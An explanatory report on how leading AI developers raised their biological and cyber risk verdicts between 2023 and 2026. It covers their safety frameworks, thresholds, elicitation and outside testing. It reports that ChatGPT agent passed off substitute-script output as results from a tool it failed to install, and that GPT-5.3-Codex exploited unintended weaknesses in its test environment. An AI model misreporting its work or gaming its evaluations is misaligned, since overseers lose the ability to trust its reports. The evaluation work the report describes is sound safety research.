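# Upward revisions of AI developers' biological and cyber risk assessments

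## What a hazard assessment consists of and which parts can change

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Much of this testing covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, which developers tend to assess together with chemical weapons. Developers publish their conclusions, most often in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its capabilities, risks and safeguards. In 2023 the leading developers reported that their models gave little or no help with either kind of attack. By 2026 they were treating new models as dangerous in both domains, though they often added that they had no proof of the danger.

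OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an example of this change within one company. In January 2024, it reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code, and treated it as High for biology and chemistry, a level that brings extra safeguards. Yet OpenAI stated that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

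The company had raised its risk assessment but still lacked proof that the risk was higher. The newer model may have been more dangerous, earlier tests may have failed to bring out abilities that models already had, or the company may have changed how much evidence it required before acting. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what goes into a risk assessment.

### The three safety frameworks

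OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each assess models under a written framework that sets out which abilities would worry the company and what it will do if a model has them. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that oblige the developer to add safeguards once a model has them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process on its own once someone connects it to equipment. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably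 hardened targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human involvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026, after a model named Astra came near the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

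Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards protect against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers, and Anthropic first applied them to its Claude Opus 4 model. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the fixed levels with periodic Risk Reports but kept the ASL-3 protections. The July version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2), but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

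Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and applied the third version in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company calls its danger lines Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which signal that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment.

### From scenario to safeguards

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who is trying to do what and with which resources. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice and a known pathogen or chemical. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, starting with reconnaissance. It then asked experts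 what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The choice of scenario matters because a model that adds nothing for a virologist may still be useful to a beginner, and the other way round.

The developer then needs a threshold, and the companies do not all draw theirs in the same currency. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds rest on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's rests on the additional harm to expect. They write expected harm for one route of attack as

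E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The contribution of AI is this quantity with the model minus the same quantity without it, summed over all routes. Access enters as a further multiplier: 1 for a model open to the public through an online service, less than 1 for a model that only vetted users can reach, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. A model that automates an attack therefore meets a capability threshold whoever holds it, but the expected harm also depends on how many attackers get to use it. The same model can be High by OpenAI's definition and still lie below Google DeepMind's line.

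The next part of an assessment is testing. For biology, tests include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and controlled trials with human participants. For cyberattacks, testers use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it must carry out an attack of many steps. One range that Anterola and colleagues draw on has 32 steps. All of these tests are stand-ins for the harm itself. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. It can follow these tests with slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies. Tests also stop being useful once they are saturated, which means that models score too high for the results to distinguish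 between them.

A model's test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get its best performance. They can write better prompts, allow several attempts, train the model further on the task, or give it a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, run code and work through many steps. They can also test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide ability. OpenAI's framework calls for the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a negligible rate of refusals. Developers' testing has sometimes fallen short of their policies. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means keeping the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026).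 It judged that there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

A developer can tell little about uplift from a raw score without comparing it with what people could do anyway. The GPT-4 trial compared participants who had the model with participants who had only the internet. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and the baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Uplift measured against a fixed past baseline includes everything that AI has added since, but a new model may add almost nothing to what is available today, because its competitors already offer the same help.

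At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Both processes leave room for judgment beyond the scores.

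An assessment can end with a result between "over" and "under" the threshold. A developer rules out an ability when it concludes from evidence that the model lacks it. If the developer cannot do that, it may treat the model as over the threshold without finding that it is, which is called a precautionary designation. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and otherwise to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. In a footnote, the company anticipated a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the risk. Google DeepMind labels the same situation "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level).

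The verdict determines the safeguards. OpenAI requires them before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. A precautionary designation brings the same safeguards as a finding of danger, so nobody can tell from the safeguards alone which one the developer made.

### What a test result can establish

A model that solves a task can do that task, unless it got lucky or the answer had leaked into its training data. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving after the test. A model's headroom is the gap between what it did in the test and what it could do with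 better elicitation, and the test does not measure that gap.

However, the lower bound applies only to the tested task, not to the harm, so a test can underestimate a model's ability and still make the model look more dangerous than it is. A high score on written virology questions does not guarantee that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, much of which depends on skills learned through hands-on practice. Google DeepMind describes model evaluations as often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

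Trials with human participants have a related problem. If a trial finds no statistically significant difference between people with a model and people without it, there may be no difference, or the trial may have been unable to detect it. The GPT-4 trial had 25 people in each of its four groups, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could have detected only very large effects. The model also lacked tools such as web browsing. Because the researchers made many comparisons, they followed good practice and set a stricter threshold for significance on each one. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if they had assessed only total accuracy. The researchers noted that standard methods guard against false alarms, but that in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm.

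A trial can show that a model gives no meaningful uplift only if it is precise enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large that was. The 2024 result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had a very large effect on those written tasks, but a moderate effect is still possible. "We found at most mild uplift" and "we cannot rule out meaningful help" are answers to different questions, so they could both be true of the same model.

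### Five parts that can move

An assessment's conclusion can change because the model improves, or because elicitation improves while the model stays the same. It can also change because the developer replaces its tests, rewords the threshold, or alters its margin of caution, which is how far below the threshold a model must be before the developer will clear it.

A hypothetical model scores 40 with basic prompting and 55 with tools on a test where the danger line is 60. A developer with no margin passes it both times. A developer with a margin of 10 passes it at 40 but gives it a precautionary designation at 55, although the model is unchanged, because the second score is within 10 points of the line. The table adds some variations.

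| What differs from the first test | Score | Line | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: basic prompting | 40 | 60 | 0 | Below |
| Elicitation: tools added | 55 | 60 | 0 | Below |
| Margin only | 40 | 60 | 10 | Below |
| Elicitation and margin | 55 | 60 | 10 | Precautionary designation |
| Model: a stronger successor | 62 | 60 | 0 | Over |
| Test: one that credits partial progress | 65 | 60 | 0 | Over |
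| Threshold: line redrawn lower | 40 | 35 | 0 | Over |

Neither better elicitation nor the margin changes the verdict on its own, but the two together do. In such a case, any estimate of how much of the change each one caused is partly arbitrary.

If risk assessments rose because models improved, only the first of the five parts needs to have changed, and successive models should score higher on the same test under the same conditions. If they rose because earlier tests under-elicited what models could do, an old model should do markedly better when retested with newer methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for both possibilities. It called for a full assessment when a model's performance had risen as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or when six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated, even for an existing model.

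A change of tests is harder to classify. A more realistic test may reveal an ability that an older one missed, which supports the under-elicitation account, or it may measure something different, which would make it a new standard. The choice of test can greatly affect how capable a model appears. In Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a cybersecurity test but none of 13 in the second version from start to finish.

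Rewording the threshold and widening the margin both count as shifts in standards. The margin is hard to trace because developers seldom state it as a number. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates.

If a revision comes from a change in standards, models with similar abilities should receive different verdicts before and after the change. The new verdict can be more or less severe. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for a time the company could not rule out that it had also reached the danger line. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better on a benchmark of biology research tasks and about the same on a virology benchmark, but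 it did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework, which Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. The company kept its safeguards in place anyway.

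## Published verdicts on biological and chemical weapons since 2023

A developer that publishes a verdict on a model may mean that the model is over a threshold, that the developer is treating it as over the threshold, or that the developer cannot rule out that it is over. These claims are easy to confuse. Developers often treat a model as dangerous because they cannot rule out the danger, but they sometimes have other reasons, such as getting safeguards ready before they need them.

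News coverage can report these claims imprecisely. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some coming models to reach its "highest risk tier". OpenAI executives had told Axios that they expected the models to trigger the High classification, which is below Critical. When OpenAI first applied the High safeguards a month later, it had not determined that the model had crossed the High threshold.

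The verdicts are also better evidence about biological weapons than about chemical ones. OpenAI has one category for both, but its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company prioritises biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results to set the level for the whole category. A High designation is therefore weak evidence about chemical weapons.

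The table lists the main verdicts. "Treated as over" marks a precautionary designation.

| Developer and model | Date | Published verdict | What the developer claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | March 2023 | No formal level | Not enough by itself to let someone make a weapon |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Below |
| OpenAI: o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Some help for experts, not for novices |
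| OpenAI: deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Below High, but "on the cusp" |
| OpenAI: o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below, but "on the cusp" |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Treated as over |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | Treated as over, still "on the cusp" |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High, not Critical | Treated as over High |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High, not Critical | Both "reaches" High and "precautionarily treated as High" |
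| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | "Meet" the threshold |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 | March 2024 | ASL-2 | Below |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | ASL-2 | Below, but later models might not be |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | Treated as over |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 | Below |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | Below CB-2 | Below, but much less clearly than earlier models |
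| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Danger line not ruled out |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold not reached | Below |

### OpenAI before the first High designation

OpenAI had no formal risk levels when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It judged that access to the model was not enough to let someone make a weapon, but could change the information available to that person, compared with a search engine. Its January 2024 trial found at most a mild uplift, which was consistent with that view. By August 2024, OpenAI was rating models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats.

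Later that year OpenAI gave a Medium rating to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company thought o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but would help novices less because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills.

In February 2025, OpenAI also gave a Medium rating to deep research, a system that searches the web over many steps and writes reports. At the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model Medium or below with safeguards in place (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025). The rating also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI later dropped from the category.

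OpenAI gave deep research the same rating as o1, but added a warning that its models were on the cusp of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would raise their rating to High. It repeated the warning in April for o3, which it also judged to be below High. The company's assessment of the risk was already rising, although its formal rating did not rise until July.

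### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined the research abilities of deep research with a visual browser and a terminal for running code. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had seen an incremental improvement over earlier models, which it described as "already on the cusp of High capability classification". Its main reason for treating the launch as High was that it believed such gains, though each might look minor alone, could together take a model across the threshold.

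OpenAI considered the gains from successive models together and acted before any one of them was decisive. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss steady improvement. For example, if a test can reliably detect a gain of five points and each new model gains three, a developer would not reliably detect any single improvement, even though four releases add twelve points. If it waits for a clear jump before raising its risk assessment, it may never raise it.

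This explains how a model could cross the threshold without anyone noticing, but not which release crossed it, and OpenAI did not claim to know. The argument would have applied almost as well to o3 in April as to ChatGPT agent in July, since OpenAI considered both close to the threshold.

The tests of ChatGPT agent gave some support to the idea of a small step. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the agent was roughly at o3's level on tasks that did not depend much on finding and combining sources, but better on tasks that did. The testers thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious actor. It was more accurate than o3 at identifying which approaches would do the most harm for the least effort, and it could handle requests with many parts in a single session. However, it failed to install a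 protein design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and passed off their output as results from the tool.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers moving between disciplines, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

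These findings do not match the High threshold very well, which concerns meaningful help for novices. The experts were more confident about help for people with some training. The findings gave OpenAI good reason to worry about the model but much less reason to conclude that it had reached the threshold, so a precautionary designation fairly reflected the evidence.

### The same level for different reasons

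OpenAI kept the High designation for GPT-5 in August 2025, but for a different reason. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, and said GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe harm. It treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be more capable.

OpenAI designated GPT-5 High within four months of placing o3 below that threshold. SecureBio tested helpful-only versions of both models and found them broadly similar, with GPT-5 slightly better on one of its agent tests and slightly worse on two others. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 was still the strongest model on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The written definition of High had not changed between the two releases. A change in OpenAI's margin of caution therefore explains the different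 verdicts on these two models better than a change in ability does. The same explanation does not fully account for the first High designation, which went to ChatGPT agent, because that model, released between the other two, had a real advantage in research tasks.

OpenAI kept the higher level of protection in later releases. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the company's approach to safeguards as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

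By July 2026, OpenAI had a more explicit way to justify the designation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI reasoned that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down. It therefore used four written tests of laboratory problem-solving, with indicative thresholds based on experts' performance. The models scored above the threshold on three tests but below it on the fourth, which asks how to correct serious errors in published laboratory procedures.

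OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the models as High, but added that laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also warned that two of the three tests the models had passed might be saturated. The models still beat the expert benchmark on those tests, but a saturated test is a poor guide to how far above the benchmark they are or whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

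With GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended the High level to smaller and faster members of a model family for the first time in any risk category, but the finding did not become firmer for any model. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some actors, but its example was again people with existing skills, namely laboratory experts with little computational experience. SecureBio also found important limitations in the model's judgment, communication and handling of risky decisions.

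The published language became firmer with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens its risk assessment by stating that the company had determined that Astra "reaches" the High level for biology and chemistry. The detailed section on biology, however, repeats the reasoning used for GPT-5.6. Three of four tests were above their thresholds, two of those might be saturated, and the model should "thus be precautionarily treated as High". The two statements make different claims, and the detailed one is the better guide to what OpenAI had established because it includes the evidence and reasoning.

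One of Astra's three passes also depended on OpenAI counting every refusal as a correct answer. Astra declined many of the questions on tacit knowledge, and its unadjusted score was below the threshold. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, because a model may know answers it refuses to give and a user could extract them by other means, but it produces an upper bound on performance. OpenAI attributed some of the very large jumps in scores mostly to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often. The other two passes did not depend on this adjustment.

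OpenAI used similarly firm wording for its next flagship. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, found that both models "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, noted that results on the tests for the High level had slightly regressed. An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), described GPT-6.2 Astra as highly capable, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". OpenAI's wording changed from "treated as" in July to "meet" in November, but neither set of test results indicates that it had found the proof it once lacked.

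SecureBio considered its most consequential finding to be that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused tasks about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Once a developer treats every flagship model as High, that level no longer distinguishes one release from the next, and testing the quality of the safeguards becomes more informative.

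### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic took its precautionary step two months before OpenAI. Until May 2025, it had released all its models under ASL-2, its baseline set of protections, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic attempts to steal them. Anthropic decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not need the stronger ASL-3 protections, but acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would.

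Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its next model, Claude Opus 4, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required those protections. It cited the pace of progress and the advantage of developing and refining the safeguards before they became necessary. Its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for GPT-5. Both companies wanted practice with safeguards they expected to need.

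Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Under its policy's rule for uncertain cases, this implied that Anthropic had concluded the less capable model was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic assessed the two models at about the same time and under the same policy, so the difference in their verdicts must come from the models themselves or from how Anthropic tested them. A rewritten threshold or a general increase in caution cannot explain it. Caution contributed to the verdict on Opus 4, but Anthropic did not apply it to every new model regardless of ability.

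The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is harder to interpret. Opus 4 was a more capable model, but Anthropic had also spent the months in between preparing the protections, so it was easier for the company to be cautious at the release than it had been in February. Anthropic cited both the pace of progress and the value of early practice, without indicating how much each mattered.

The designation brought new protections, including classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material in real time. Anthropic accepted that they might occasionally block legitimate questions. It designed them to block extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, beyond what people could already do without language models, but not single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.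 It also used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI similarly noted that laboratory studies could change its conclusion about GPT-5.6. A precautionary designation is meant to last only until better evidence arrives, but Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it abandoned its fixed safety levels in February 2026, and OpenAI was still applying High safeguards in November 2026, sixteen months after it first adopted them.

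### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In August 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold. For a time, the company lacked the evidence to rule out that the model had also passed the danger threshold, but it did not find that the model had done so.

The published verdict for Gemini 3 Pro that November was lower than before, but the level of protection did not change. OpenAI and Anthropic increased protection although neither had found that its model had crossed the risk threshold.

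xAI and Meta published much less in this period. Meta reported in July 2024 that a trial had found no significant uplift for chemical and biological attacks from its Llama 3.1 model. For Llama 4, in April 2025, it described the kinds of tests it had run on such weapons but gave no results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a model card until August. Its risk framework relied heavily on how often a model answers forbidden questions with its safeguards on, which is a measure of the safeguards and leaves open how dangerous the model would be without them.

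A developer that publishes no warning may still have models as capable as those that other developers warn about. SecureBio included Grok 4 in the comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On the text-only version of a virology test, Grok 4 scored 45.8%, against 46.0% for GPT-5 and 44.8% for o3. It did better than both on practical molecular biology and worse on a test of rare expert knowledge. OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High based on broadly comparable results. Counting only published warnings would make the danger look concentrated in the companies that reported the most about it.

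### The thresholds that developers still considered uncrossed

Developers raised their risk assessments mainly for help to people with basic training in making known weapons, and much less for novel weapons or expert users. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for more advanced protections. OpenAI had experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences organisation, examine whether ChatGPT agent could help to design new biological threats. They found that it could bring together published work effectively, but that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources with designing feasible and dangerous new threats. They rated none of its responses as Critical.

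OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its 2026 models. GPT-5.6 scored below the indicative thresholds on all three tests of biological design. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced two of these tests with three new ones. The model had to predict, for example, how mutations would change the function of a human protein, or how well bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI chose harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and three of the tests used unpublished laboratory data so that the model could not have learned the answers in advance. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, as did a helpful-only version on the three new ones.

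OpenAI could rule out Critical capability with more confidence than it could confirm High capability, because failure on a necessary step is good evidence that a model cannot complete the whole task, while a good score on a written test does not show whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory. If an expert needs help with biological design to make a new weapon, and the model is poor at biological design, then the model is probably below Critical.

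The argument still depends on whether the tests measure the necessary step and whether the thresholds are set correctly. OpenAI acknowledged that the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It based its preliminary figures on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expected to change them as it learned more. It also listed creative ideation, which tests of prediction do not directly measure, as a separate bottleneck.

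SecureBio's results for Astra were more mixed. A helpful-only version gave the first response SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, but expert reviewers were unsure the method would be efficient and reliable enough to work in practice. Astra also got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of its virology test, and a helpful-only version did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reproducing biological AI models from published papers. But Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens and worse on the test of rare expert knowledge. Mowshowitz saw small net progress on the Critical-level tests with GPT-6.2. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical designation in biology, though he was "not so confident that they don't".

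Anthropic has expressed a similar loss of confidence. It judged Claude Mythos 5, like earlier models, to be below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but described this finding as much less clear than it had been for those models. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also issued warnings, about deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respectively, without changing their formal verdicts. Each company made a precautionary designation within five months. Two cases are too few to support a forecast, but they are a reason to read the stated confidence as closely as the verdict.

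## Published verdicts on cyberattack capability since 2023

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack capability in February 2026, nearly seven months after it had done so for biology. Less than seven months later, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cyberattack capability, the top level of its framework. OpenAI's highest verdict in biology was still High in November 2026. It had better evidence for the Critical verdict than for any earlier one because its staff had watched the model break into real, well-protected software.

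In the table, "treated as over" again means that the designation was precautionary. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so its entries report what the company said about each model.

| Developer and model | Date | Published verdict | What the developer claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | March 2023 | No formal level | Some help, but little beyond existing tools |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Below |
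| OpenAI: o1 | December 2024 | Low | Below |
| OpenAI: deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Below High |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Below High | Below |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | Below, but High expected soon |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | Below, but High expected soon |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | Treated as over |
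| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking | Early 2026 | High | Treated as over |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High, not Critical | Over High, Critical ruled out |
| OpenAI: Astra, before release | August 2026 | Possibly Critical | Critical not ruled out |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | "Meets" the threshold |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Below the danger line |
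| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Below the danger line |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | No formal level | Much better at fixing flaws than exploiting them |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No formal level | Too capable for general release |

### Before the first High designation

In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 could help with some parts of a cyberattack, such as drafting phishing messages, but offered little that existing hacking tools did not. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o and o1 Low for cybersecurity, although it already rated o1 Medium for biology. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology but rated it below High for cybersecurity. A general rise in caution would probably have changed both ratings, so OpenAI's reasons for the change that month were specific to biology.

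Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, before Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for biological and related weapons that August. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber threshold in November. Google DeepMind judged both Pro models to be below the higher level of cyber capability that it considers dangerous.

OpenAI made its first forecast the same month. In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), it called its new programming model "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. It repeated the forecast a month later in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, and explained what was still missing.

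OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits (working ways to abuse flaws in software), automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It tested exploit-finding with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, automation with its own cyber range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public test in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was stronger than earlier models but not consistent enough to be rated High.

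The forecast came true eleven weeks after OpenAI first made it. In biology, about five months passed between the first warning that models were about to reach High and the first High designation.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the limits of passing a test

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, the same wording it had used for ChatGPT agent in biology. It still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three cyber tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out.

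OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It can therefore rule out High if a model fails any one of them. Passing all three removes that basis for clearing the model but doesn't prove it is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along paths set in advance, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The simulated networks in the cyber range had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, and fewer of the distractions that build up in a network people actually use.

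GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% against 87%. OpenAI had not given GPT-5.2-Codex the higher risk rating because it lacked consistency, which OpenAI tested with CVE-Bench. The newer model's higher rating therefore seems to have depended partly on a small gain near the threshold.

The clear improvement was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. OpenAI had added four of the scenarios for this release. GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten of the 11 older ones, only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the count is a poor measure of reliability.

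OpenAI put more weight on how the model had succeeded. In one scenario, earlier models had needed hints about where to look inside a program, while GPT-5.3-Codex recognised the opportunity, analysed the program and completed the attack without help. In two others, it found and exploited weaknesses in the test environment that OpenAI had not put there. It still failed two of the hardest scenarios, including one that required it to evade security software.

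### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company that measures the offensive cyber abilities of AI models, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and was less impressed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports average success rates of 86% on single tasks in network security, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection. But the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. It often made a plausible start, then lost track of the attack between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

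Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High. GPT-5.2 had scored higher than the new model on network tasks (100%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (80%). The comparison is not entirely fair, because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's programming tool and the older ones in its own scaffold. Even so, its results show no sign of a jump in ability between December and February. Irregular reasonably described the precautionary High designation as a conservative choice about deployment.

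OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High for the same reasons as GPT-5.3-Codex, although it did slightly worse on the cyber range, solving 11 of 15 scenarios. On Irregular's long scenarios, it solved five of 11, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Both tests are meant to measure long operations, but they rank the two models in opposite orders, so the choice of test can decide the verdict for models this close to the threshold.

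In May 2026, OpenAI treated a model from its Instant line as High for cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

### Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview

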